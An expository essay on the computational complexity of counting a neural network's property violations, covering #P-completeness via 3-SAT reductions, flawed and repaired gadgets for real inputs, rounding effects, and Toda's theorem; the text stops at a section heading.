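# The computational complexity of counting a neural network's property violations

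## What is being counted, and how is the difficulty measured?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input of some stated kind, or finding an input on which it misbehaves. Classical verifiers answer yes or no, while quantitative verifiers return the number of inputs that break the requirement, or their share of all inputs. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, built an approximate counter for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) then defined the problem for general networks in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, where DNN stands for deep neural network and # for "number of". Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, and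 it gives a fairly exact account of how much harder it is to count violations than to decide whether any exist.

A yes/no verdict does not show how often a network violates a property. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark in the field, consists of 45 small networks, and Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of them violate one of its standard safety properties. A verifier returns the same verdict for all 34, which gives no reason to prefer one to another. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) similarly point out that after a verifier finds one bad input for a network that steers a robot, it is still unclear whether the network fails almost always or only in extremely rare cases.

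### Networks, properties and violations

A ReLU network is a function built in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. The weights are set during training and stay fixed during verification.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network of this kind that returns the larger of two numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output neuron adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which equals max(x₁, x₂). Bollig then puts less tidy weights into the same layout. The new network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It appears to compute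 the maximum with a small error, but three test points and a glance at the weights aren't enough to determine how large the error can get.

A property of a neural network has two parts. The *precondition* specifies which inputs the property covers, and the *postcondition* specifies what the output must satisfy for all of those inputs. For instance, a robustness property for an image classifier may have the precondition "the image differs only slightly from this photograph of a dog" and the postcondition "the label is still dog". A *violation* is an input that meets the precondition but whose output fails the postcondition.

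Marzari and colleagues use a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Their precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their postcondition is that the output is at least 0. On the input (1, 0) the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 5 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. So (1, 0) is a violation, and a yes/no verifier can stop there. (In the formulas of this literature the letter Q usually stands for the negated requirement, here "output below 0", because a verifier searches for inputs that satisfy the formula it receives.)

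Dividing each input's range into steps of 0.01 gives 101 values per input and 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. The network's output is negative on 8,951 of them. The *violation count*, here 8,951, is the number of violations in a finite set of inputs. The *violation rate* is this count divided by the number of inputs that meet the precondition, here 8,951/10,201, or 87.7%.

### Four questions about one network

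For a given network, property and finite set of inputs, S is the set of those inputs that meet the precondition, and V is the set of violations in S. We assume that S is not empty.

- **Existence:** does V contain anything at all? In the example it does.
- **Count:** how many elements does V have? In the example, 8,951.
- **Threshold:** is |V|/|S| greater than some given number θ? In the example the answer is yes for θ = 0.5 and no for θ = 0.9.
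- **Estimate:** what is |V| or |V|/|S|, up to an error fixed in advance and with a small chance of failure? In the example 88% will do, if an error of one percentage point is acceptable.

A method for the exact count can also be used for the other three if |S| is known. |S| is a simple product when the precondition limits each input to a range, but computing it for a complicated precondition can itself be a hard counting problem.

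### Why the set of inputs is finite

If inputs are real-valued, there can be infinitely many violations to count. A ReLU network is continuous, so if its output is −5 at (1, 0), it is also negative at the infinitely many points close enough to (1, 0). On real inputs, one has to measure the volume of the violating region instead. The standard complexity classes also concern problems about finite strings of symbols, and a real number may have no finite description.

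Marzari and colleagues defend the grid by arguing that a machine represents numbers with finitely many digits anyway, so one can use the finest grid it can represent. I think this is a good defence of fine grids but a weaker one of coarse grids, because a count at steps of 0.01 leaves out the points in between, which may contain more violations.

In the simplest finite case, each input variable is either 0 or 1, so a network with n input variables has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Most of the theory uses this case. It loses little generality because a fixed-point number with k binary digits is a weighted sum of those digits, and these weights can be multiplied into the weights of the network's first layer. A network with fixed-point inputs can therefore be rewritten as one with binary inputs.

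Counting is difficult because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A laptop can run the small network on all 10,201 points almost instantly. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the same spacing gives about 10.5 billion points. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 input bits, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images, too many for any computer to ever check one at a time.

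The violation rate also weights all inputs equally. The figure of 87.7% is the chance that a grid point drawn uniformly at random violates the property. In practice, some inputs occur far more often than others, so the share of inputs that violate the property in use can be much higher or lower than the violation rate.

### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

An *instance* of one of these problems is a description of a network and a property, with every weight written in binary. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of the instance's length, such as the square or the cube. Running a network on one input takes polynomial time, since it needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Trying all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits takes more than polynomial time, because each additional bit doubles the number of runs.

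Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case as instances grow. They are evidence that no algorithm is fast on all networks, but they don't rule out one that is fast on a particular trained network, or even on most networks people build.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes/no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The existence question belongs to NP because a violating input is itself a proof, which can be checked by running the network on it. *coNP* is the class of yes/no problems whose no answers have such proofs. The question of whether the property holds on every input in the set belongs to coNP, since one violation proves that the answer is no. No known kind of proof for a yes answer is short for every network. It is still a conjecture that P differs from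 NP, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The usual starting point is 3-SAT. Each instance is a formula, given as a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A reduction from 3-SAT to the existence question turns a formula into a network that has a violation exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast way to find violations would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

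A problem is *complete* for NP or coNP if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. The existence question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time verifier that worked on all ReLU networks would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, including problems in timetabling and circuit design.

An ordinary reduction preserves only whether a solution exists. It might turn a formula with twelve satisfying assignments into a network with one violation, or with a million. A *parsimonious reduction* also preserves the number of solutions, so the network would have exactly twelve violations. Proofs that counting is hard need a parsimonious reduction or some other way to recover the original number.

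### #P, oracles and PP

The class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains functions that output whole numbers, whereas NP contains yes/no problems. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) defines a function f as being in #P if there is a polynomial-time checker such that, for every x, f(x) is the number of candidate proofs y that the checker accepts, where the length of y is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. For the violation count, x describes the network and the property, y is a candidate input, and the checker runs the network on y and accepts if y violates the property.

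Completeness for #P involves an *oracle*, an imagined subroutine that answers any question of a given type in a single step. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues illustrates the idea with an ordinary yes/no verifier, which it calls twice on a region of inputs, once to look for a violation and once to look for an input that is not a violation. A region without violations adds nothing to the count, and a region with only violations adds all its points. The counter cuts any mixed region in half and repeats the process on each half. If the verifier is an NP oracle, each call counts as one step, however hard the search is. The number of calls can still be exponential, because the border between violations and other inputs may run through exponentially many regions.

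A function in #P is *#P-complete* if an oracle for it, meaning a device that returns its values in one step, would let a computer evaluate every function in #P in polynomial time. The violation count is #P-complete, so an oracle for it would let a computer count the satisfying assignments of a formula, or the timetables that meet a school's constraints, in polynomial time.

The class for the threshold question is *PP*, which contains the yes/no problems whose answer is yes when more than half of the candidate proofs pass the check. (Arora and Barak write "at least half", which defines the same class.) "Is the violation rate above one half?" is a problem of this type when every setting of the input bits meets the precondition. Adding dummy candidates that always pass, or always fail, can shift other thresholds to one half.

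Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that one very restricted family of networks gives complete problems for all of these classes. Each network has three neurons per layer, any number of layers and a single input. The input is a number with n base-4 digits, each 1 or 3, so it has 2ⁿ possible values. Deciding whether some input yields the output 0 is NP-complete, and deciding whether the output is at least 1 on every input is coNP-complete. Counting the inputs that yield 0 is #P-complete, and deciding whether more than half of them do is PP-complete. These problems therefore remain hard for narrow networks, at least when the networks can be deep.

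### Two meanings of "roughly"

A guarantee can bound an estimate's error in two ways, and the difference matters greatly. A *multiplicative approximation* lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count |V|, between |V|/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)|V|. An *additive approximation* estimates the violation rate with an absolute error of at most ε.

For the running example the choice hardly matters. With ε = 0.01, the additive guarantee allows estimates from 86.7% to 88.7%, and the multiplicative one allows estimates from 86.9% to 88.6%. The choice matters much more for a network with a true violation rate of one in a million. The additive guarantee then allows an estimate of zero, which is off by only 0.000001, but also an estimate of 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The multiplicative guarantee allows only estimates between about 0.99 and 1.01 in a million, and it rules out zero for every choice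 of ε. If the network handled a billion uniformly random inputs a day, it would produce about a thousand violations daily, and the additive guarantee would allow any estimate from zero to about ten million.

A softened version of the threshold question has the same weakness. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, require a test to answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ when the violation rate is at most θ, and no with at least the same probability when the rate exceeds θ + η. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable. With θ = 0 and η = 0.001, the test may therefore pass a network with a violation rate of one in a million.

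Additive estimates are easy to get by running the network on random inputs. The number of samples needed depends on ε and the desired confidence, but not on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. For a multiplicative estimate, the same method needs samples in proportion to one over the violation rate, according to *Lecture 4*, notes from a University of Washington course. If one input in a million violates the property, a hundred thousand random inputs will contain no violation about 90% of the time.

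The standard notion of an efficient multiplicative approximation is the *fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme*, or FPRAS. *Lecture 11* (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026) defines it as a randomized algorithm that takes an instance and an ε, runs in time polynomial in the instance's length and in 1/ε, and returns a number within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 3/4. Repeated runs can make the chance of failure as small as one likes with modest extra computation. On the running example with ε = 0.01, an FPRAS would have to return a number between about 8,862 and 9,041. If the true count is zero, both bounds are zero, so the algorithm has to return exactly zero.

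Finding a solution, counting solutions exactly and counting them approximately can differ in difficulty, and Rubinfeld and Dour see no simple trend across the several problems they compare. For formulas that are an "and" of many "or" clauses, like those of 3-SAT, all three tasks are hard. For an "or" of many "and" clauses, a satisfying assignment is easy to find and the exact count is #P-complete, but an FPRAS exists. The spanning trees of a graph, which are the sets of edges that connect all its points without forming a loop, are easy to find and easy to count exactly. General ReLU networks behave like the formulas of 3-SAT because a network can imitate such a formula clause by clause.

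## Why is counting violations #P-complete when finding one is NP-complete?

A polynomial-time reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network whose violations match the formula's satisfying assignments one to one. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, and counting violations is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete. The argument is short when every input is 0 or 1, but real-valued inputs need an extra gadget, and the first published one didn't work.

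### Turning a formula into a network

The construction comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on a verifier for ReLU networks. They start by assuming that every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and they build the network from small parts called gadgets:

- **Literals.** A literal is a variable or its negation. The network uses x for "x" and 1 − x for "not x", so a true literal has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0.
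- **Clauses.** For a clause with literals l₁, l₂ and l₃, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃). If all three literals are false, the ReLU receives 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less and the result is 1.
- **Output.** The network adds up the clause values. With m clauses, the sum equals m exactly when every clause is true.

The precondition is that each input is 0 or 1, and the postcondition is that the output stays below m. A violation is therefore an input with output m, which is a satisfying assignment. (It may seem odd to call a satisfying assignment a violation, but the reduction is free to forbid any output it likes.)

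Take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). For the clause with the negations, the ReLU receives 1 − (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂) − x₃, which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1. The whole network is

y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1).

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | Output y | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
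| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

The formula has six satisfying assignments out of eight, and the network has a violation count of six and a violation rate of 75%.

The ReLU caps each clause at 1. Without the cap, the network would add up true literals. On the input (1, 1, 0), the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" has two true literals and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" has none, so the total would be 2 and this input would look like a satisfying assignment.

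A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with n inputs, m hidden neurons and one output. All weights are −1, 0 or 1, so writing the network down takes polynomial time.

### From one formula to all of #P

This reduction is parsimonious because the network's inputs are the assignments themselves. It adds no input variables, so satisfying assignments and violations correspond one to one. The violation count is also in #P, since a checker can run the network on any candidate input. The count is therefore #P-complete, because counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, a problem known as #3-SAT, is #P-complete. Leslie Valiant proved this about #3-SAT in 1979, and Marzari and colleagues rely on his result for their theorem.

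To show why #3-SAT is so general, one usually writes a checker's computation as a formula. For a function f in #P and a given x, one can write the checker as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes the bits of a candidate proof as input. The formula has a variable for each of these bits and each gate. If a gate g computes "a and b", the formula contains the clauses "not g or a", "not g or b" and "g or not a or not b", which all hold exactly when g has the correct value. Repeating a literal pads a short clause to three literals. One more clause requires the circuit's output to be true.

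The bits of the proof determine the value of every gate, so each proof the checker accepts extends to exactly one satisfying assignment, and each proof it rejects extends to none. Since f(x) is the number of accepted proofs, the formula has f(x) satisfying assignments, and the network built from it has f(x) violations. A single call to an oracle that counts violations therefore computes f(x) for any f in #P.

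One violation is a short proof that violations exist. Six violations prove that the count is at least six, but they don't rule out a seventh, and there is no known kind of short proof that always would when no seventh exists. If the count is 2⁵⁰, even listing the violations is impractical.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

Verifiers usually work with real inputs and with preconditions made of linear inequalities. Such a precondition can't allow 0 and 1 while excluding everything in between, because linear inequalities that hold at two points also hold halfway between them. The reduction then fails, because some violations don't correspond to any assignment. At (½, ½, ½), every literal equals ½, negated or not, so the literals of each clause sum to 1.5 and the clause gadget returns 1. The output in the example is 2, so this point is one of those violations.

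The same thing happens with every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. For example, eight possible clauses use each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ once, with or without a negation. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so their conjunction is unsatisfiable. The network for this formula outputs 7 on all eight binary inputs but 8 at (½, ½, ½). The plain reduction therefore gives wrong answers even to the existence question when inputs can be real numbers.

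For counting, the error can be very large. If the example network's inputs range over a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then 686,901 of the 1,030,301 grid points are violations, but the formula still has only six satisfying assignments.

The gadget that Katz and colleagues added to exclude intermediate inputs doesn't exclude any. For each input x, it computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, believing that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 passes. At x = ½, for example, both terms are zero.

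Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ and requires the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the result is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. At x = ½ it is −½. With one such gadget per input, the violations on real inputs are the satisfying assignments and nothing else. (Katz and colleagues also repaired their gadget, in a slightly different way, in an extended version of their paper.)

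Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the proof that the existence question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used a violating input as the short proof but gave no bound on how many digits a real-valued input needs. Sälzer and Lange instead use an *activation pattern*, the record of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is known, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns 0, so the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input fits the pattern and violates the property. Their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), uses the same argument to supply the missing bound, showing that if a violation exists, there is also one with polynomially many digits. This gap doesn't affect the count on binary inputs, where every candidate has exactly n bits.

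The broken gadget does affect a claim by Marzari and colleagues, who prove #P-completeness by arguing that the reduction of Katz and colleagues gives a bijection, or one-to-one match, between satisfying assignments and violations. This holds for binary inputs but not for the version with the small ε, where each assignment would correspond to a small box of inputs even if the gadget had worked as intended. With ε = 0.02 and a grid in steps of 0.01, the values 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would all pass as "false" and three more would pass as "true". Each of the six satisfying assignments in the example would then account for 27 grid points, and dividing by 27 would recover the right number. But the actual gadget excludes nothing. This version also accepts any output from m(1 − ε) to m, because its clause values can fall slightly below 1, so all 726,109 grid points with an output from 1.96 to 2 count as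 violations, and no simple division recovers the six assignments from that total.

Marzari and colleagues assume discrete inputs, which isn't enough, since a grid with steps of 0.01 contains ½. Their theorem is still correct, because one can either restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 or add the gadget of Sälzer and Lange. The gadget gives the right count on any grid that includes 0 and 1, as long as the network computes exactly.

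### Why NP-completeness is not enough

Marzari and colleagues warn that we can't generally conclude that the count is #P-complete just because the existence question is NP-complete. One reason is that an ordinary reduction can change the number of solutions.

Suppose the reduction adds a fourth input z to the network, where z can be 0 or 1 if x₁ = 1 but must be 0 if x₁ = 0. Every satisfying assignment with x₁ = 1 then yields two violations, and every satisfying assignment with x₁ = 0 yields one. The network still has a violation exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the reduction still proves NP-hardness. The formula in the table has three satisfying assignments with x₁ = 1 and three with x₁ = 0, which gives nine violations. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) has four with x₁ = 1 and one with x₁ = 0, which also gives nine. The number of violations therefore doesn't determine whether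 the formula has six satisfying assignments or five.

The count also depends on what is counted, because the existence question has at least two natural kinds of short proof, violating inputs and activation patterns. In the example network, all six violating inputs have the same activation pattern, with both hidden neurons off (a neuron is "on" if its weighted sum is above zero), so counting inputs gives six and counting patterns that contain a violation gives one. The existence question has the same answer either way, but the two counts are different functions, and proving that one is hard to compute doesn't directly prove that the other is.

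Counting versions of the familiar NP-complete problems have nearly always turned out to be #P-complete, but each of them needed its own proof.

Some tools count violations by translating a network into a formula and passing it to a program that counts satisfying assignments. To keep the formula short, the translation usually introduces extra variables, which can turn one solution of the original problem into several solutions of the formula. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* addresses this with a condition called *equi-witnessability*. Every solution of the original problem must extend to a solution of the formula, and dropping the extra variables from any solution of the formula must give a solution of the original problem. The tool then counts the distinct settings of the original variables, which gives the correct number even if some settings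 extend in several ways.

### How small can a hard network be?

The networks in these reductions are artificial, but several obvious limits on a network's size or structure don't make counting easy.

A single hidden layer is enough, even for real inputs. Sälzer and Lange merge the clause gadgets and the 0-or-1 gadgets into one layer. For the example formula, their network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1),

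where each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so that the layer has eight. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is 1.5. The three distances add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and a false clause can only lower the total. The output is therefore 1.5 at the six satisfying assignments and smaller everywhere else, for instance 0.5 at (0, 0, 0) and 0 at (½, ½, ½). In general the layer has 2n + m neurons. Sälzer and Lange use this network to prove that the existence question is NP-hard, but since the match is one to one, it preserves the count as well.

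They also show that the existence question stays NP-hard even if all weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative rational number and one positive rational number, whichever two are chosen.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues prove in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that counting is also #P-hard for binarized networks. Their reduction turns any formula made of clauses into a binarized network and a property that together have exactly the same solutions as the formula. A *threshold neuron* outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value and 0 otherwise. It can compute a clause because a clause is true exactly when the values of its literals sum to at least 1.

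All of these networks get wider as the formula grows, while the three-neuron networks of Bournez and colleagues only get deeper. Their single input has to encode a whole assignment, so each of its base-4 digits stands for one variable, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". For example, the assignment (1, 1, 0) has the digits 1, 1, 3, which give the input 1/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 23/64.

The base-4 encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 so that a ReLU network can extract the leading digit. Numbers with leading digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers with leading digit 3 lie between ¾ and 1. No encoded input lies between ½ and ¾, so the network can compute a continuous function that equals 1 up to ½, 8x − 3 from ½ to ¾, and 3 from there on. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work because the leading digit changes from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can't compute a function that jumps. Subtracting the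 extracted base-4 digit from 4x removes it and moves the other digits up one place. For example, 23/64 has digits 1, 1, 3, and 4 × 23/64 − 1 = 7/16 has digits 1, 3.

The network carries two numbers from layer to layer, the encoded assignment x and a flag p that starts at 0. It processes the clauses one at a time:

1. It replaces p with ¾ + p/4. This marks the new clause as unsatisfied and moves the record of earlier clauses one base-4 place down.
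2. It extracts the digits of x one by one. At the first digit that makes the clause true, it subtracts ¾ from p.
3. It puts each extracted digit back at the end of x. After n digits, x has its original value again and is ready for the next clause.

At the end, p has one base-4 digit for each clause, which is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 3 if it isn't, so p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. In the running example, the input 23/64 satisfies "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" but not "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", so it gives 3/4. The input 63/64, which encodes (0, 0, 0), gives 3/16. The other six encoded inputs give 0. The number of zeros therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments, which is why counting zeros is #P-complete for these networks.

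This result rules out a fast exact method that works for all narrow networks, but it needs high precision and a depth that grows in proportion to nm. Encoding an assignment to n variables takes about 2n bits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant bits, can hold about 26 variables. That gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. The hardness appears only if the precision of the input can grow with the formula.

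With one neuron per layer, the problem becomes easy. Each layer computes ReLU(ah + b) from the previous value h, which either never decreases or never increases as h grows. A chain of such layers behaves the same way, so the inputs with output 0 form a single interval. Bournez and colleagues show how to compute this interval in polynomial time and then find an encoded input inside it, if one exists, by choosing one digit at a time.

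Counting is just as easy here, because the encoded inputs come in the same order as binary numbers. With three digits, they are 21, 23, 29, 31, 53, 55, 61 and 63, each divided by 64. If the output is 0 only between 0.4 and 0.9, the inputs that give 0 run from the third, 29/64, to the sixth, 55/64, so there are four. For longer inputs, one can compute the two positions directly from the digits and get the count from their difference, without listing the inputs in between.

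The complexity for two neurons per layer is unknown, though Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the existence question is NP-hard. They also leave open whether their counting result extends to all real inputs between 0 and 1.

### What changes when the computer rounds

The reductions so far use exact arithmetic, but real networks use values with a limited number of bits, and the hardware rounds after each operation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines how this affects the problem of deciding whether a violation exists. It compares properties made of linear inequalities with properties that can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. It also distinguishes networks whose weights are already in the limited number format from networks with exact weights, for which the format is a separate part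 of the instance.

| Arithmetic | Linear properties | Properties of individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the limited format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

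PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP. NEXPTIME is larger still and allows proofs of exponential length.

Rounding doesn't make the existence question easier. The gadgets in the reduction from 3-SAT use only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which nearly every number format represents exactly. Their sums are at most the number of clauses, so the reduction has no rounding error in a format with enough bits for that number.

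The results of Alsmann and colleagues suggest that the jump to PSPACE requires both a language that can describe individual bits and a separately specified width. An instance can specify a width of 1,000,000 bits with seven digits, so a single input may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and it no longer serves as a short proof. For linear properties, they argue that if a violating input exists, a short one does too. (Their proof is brief and borrows a bound for exact linear programs without treating the rounding in detail, so it is probably the least secure part of the table.) For properties of individual bits, there may be no short violating input. They attribute the jump to the richer language rather than the limited precision, but properties of individual bits stay NP-complete when the weights are already in the format.

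These existence results also have consequences for counting. If the weights are in the limited format, each input number has as many bits as a weight. A checker can then run the network on any candidate in polynomial time, so the violation count is in #P. If the bit width is instead given as a separate number, the count can be too large for #P. A function in #P returns a number with at most polynomially many digits, because there are at most exponentially many candidate proofs. With inputs of a million bits, there can be 2^1,000,000 violations, and the number of digits in the count grows exponentially with the length of the instance. So the existence question for linear properties can be NP-complete while the count isn't in #P.

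Rounding can also break the one-to-one match. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, ½ − 2⁻⁶⁰ rounds to ½, so the gadget of Sälzer and Lange returns 0 for x = 2⁻⁶⁰ as well as for x = 0. The answer to the existence question is still correct, because the clause gadgets also treat this value as 0. But a huge number of floating-point values are this close to zero, and they all count as "false". Values near 1 are much further apart, and only 1 itself counts as "true". If K values count as "false", a satisfying assignment with two false variables produces K² violations, while one with no false variables produces only one. This distorts the count in the same way as the extra input z. Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 avoids the problem, and so does a fixed-point format, where the spacing is the same everywhere and ½ − x needs no rounding.

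## What does Toda's theorem imply for exact counts and thresholds?

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a single exact count is enough to answer any question built from a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. A yes/no verifier only determines whether a violation exists, so even a perfect one is probably not enough to compute exact violation counts in polynomial time.

### Questions with more than one quantifier

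The question "Does some input violate the property?" has one quantifier, "there is". Repairing a network raises a question with two quantifiers: is there a change to these weights after which no input violates the property? A proposed change isn't a short proof in the sense of NP, because checking it means verifying the changed network on every input.

Level k of the *polynomial hierarchy* contains the problems that can be stated with k alternating quantifiers over strings of polynomial length, followed by a polynomial-time check.

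| Level | Example | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this input violate the property? | none |
| 1 | Does any input violate the property? | there is |
| 2 | Is there a change to these weights after which no input violates the property? | there is, for all |
| 3 | Is there a change to these weights such that, whatever sticker someone puts on a stop sign, the network recognises the sign from some angle? | there is, for all, there is |

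Each level from 1 up also has a version that starts with "for all", which is coNP at level 1. Equivalently, level k + 1 is NP with an oracle for level k.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the repair question as complete for level 2. This is easy to show when only certain constants in the network may change, and only to 0 or 1. A formula with two groups of variables, u and v, can be turned into a network whose changeable constants are the u variables and whose inputs are the v variables. A repair is then a setting of u for which no setting of v satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard complete problem for level 2.

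A backdoored image classifier gives a label of the attacker's choice to every image that carries a certain patch of pixels. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is also complete for level 2 if the pixel values come from a finite list. Wurm shows why repair needs a finite list of weights to fit into the hierarchy. If weights can be any real numbers in some range, each neuron multiplies one unknown by another, and even deciding whether some choice of weights and input produces a violation is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers.

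If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy *collapses* to P, because a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the innermost quantifier and the check that follows it, then the next quantifier, and so on. If NP contains all of level 2, every higher level collapses into NP. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that many conjecture that NP is strictly smaller than level 2.

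### Why a perfect verifier is probably not enough

Toda's theorem states that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for one #P function can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The violation count is #P-complete, so it can serve as that function.

A polynomial-time exact violation counter would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy to P. This follows even without Toda's theorem, because such a counter would also decide whether any violations exist, which already gives P = NP.

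Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could compute exact violation counts by calling a fast, perfect verifier as an NP oracle. By Toda's theorem, the same algorithm could help answer questions from every level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse to level 2. An oracle for the repair question would be more powerful, but if it were enough for exact counting, the hierarchy would still collapse to level 3. In general, no oracle from a fixed level is enough for exact counting unless the hierarchy collapses.

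Wurm points out that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier can't decide whether a network has a backdoor. A single exact violation count can decide this, but the count is for a different and much larger network.

### Isolating one solution

Toda's proof uses *parity questions*, which ask whether the number of solutions is odd. Parity alone doesn't determine whether solutions exist. For example, the formula from the previous section, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), has six satisfying assignments and an unsatisfiable formula has zero, but both counts are even.

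Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani solved this problem in 1986 by adding *random parity constraints*, which remove solutions until there is a fair chance that exactly one is left. A constraint includes each variable with probability ½, and a coin flip decides whether the sum of the included variables must be even or odd. Any solution meets a given constraint with probability ½, and any two different solutions both meet it with probability ¼.

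In the example, the constraint "x₁ + x₂ is even" leaves only (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) of the six solutions. Adding "x₂ + x₃ is odd" leaves only (0, 0, 1). The number of solutions is now odd, so the answer to the parity question is now yes.

With N solutions and m constraints, each solution survives with probability p = 2⁻ᵐ. The chance that exactly one survives is at least Np − N(N − 1)p². For N = 6 and m = 4, this is 6/16 − 30/256, or about 26%. Some m between 2 and n + 1 makes the expected number of survivors, Np, lie between ¼ and ½, and the chance of a single survivor is then at least 3/16. Because N is unknown, the method picks m at random from these n values. *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem* (Fried and Yaron, 2025) turns Toda's proof into an explicit algorithm and uses the bound 1/(8n) for the overall chance of success.

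The experiment can give a wrong answer only when the formula has a solution. If it has none, adding constraints can't create any, so the count stays at zero. An algorithm can therefore repeat the experiment with fresh constraints and answer yes if any count is odd. With 40n repetitions, the chance of missing an existing solution is below 1%. Thus an efficient randomized algorithm with an oracle for parity questions can solve every problem in NP.

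### Repeating the step at every level

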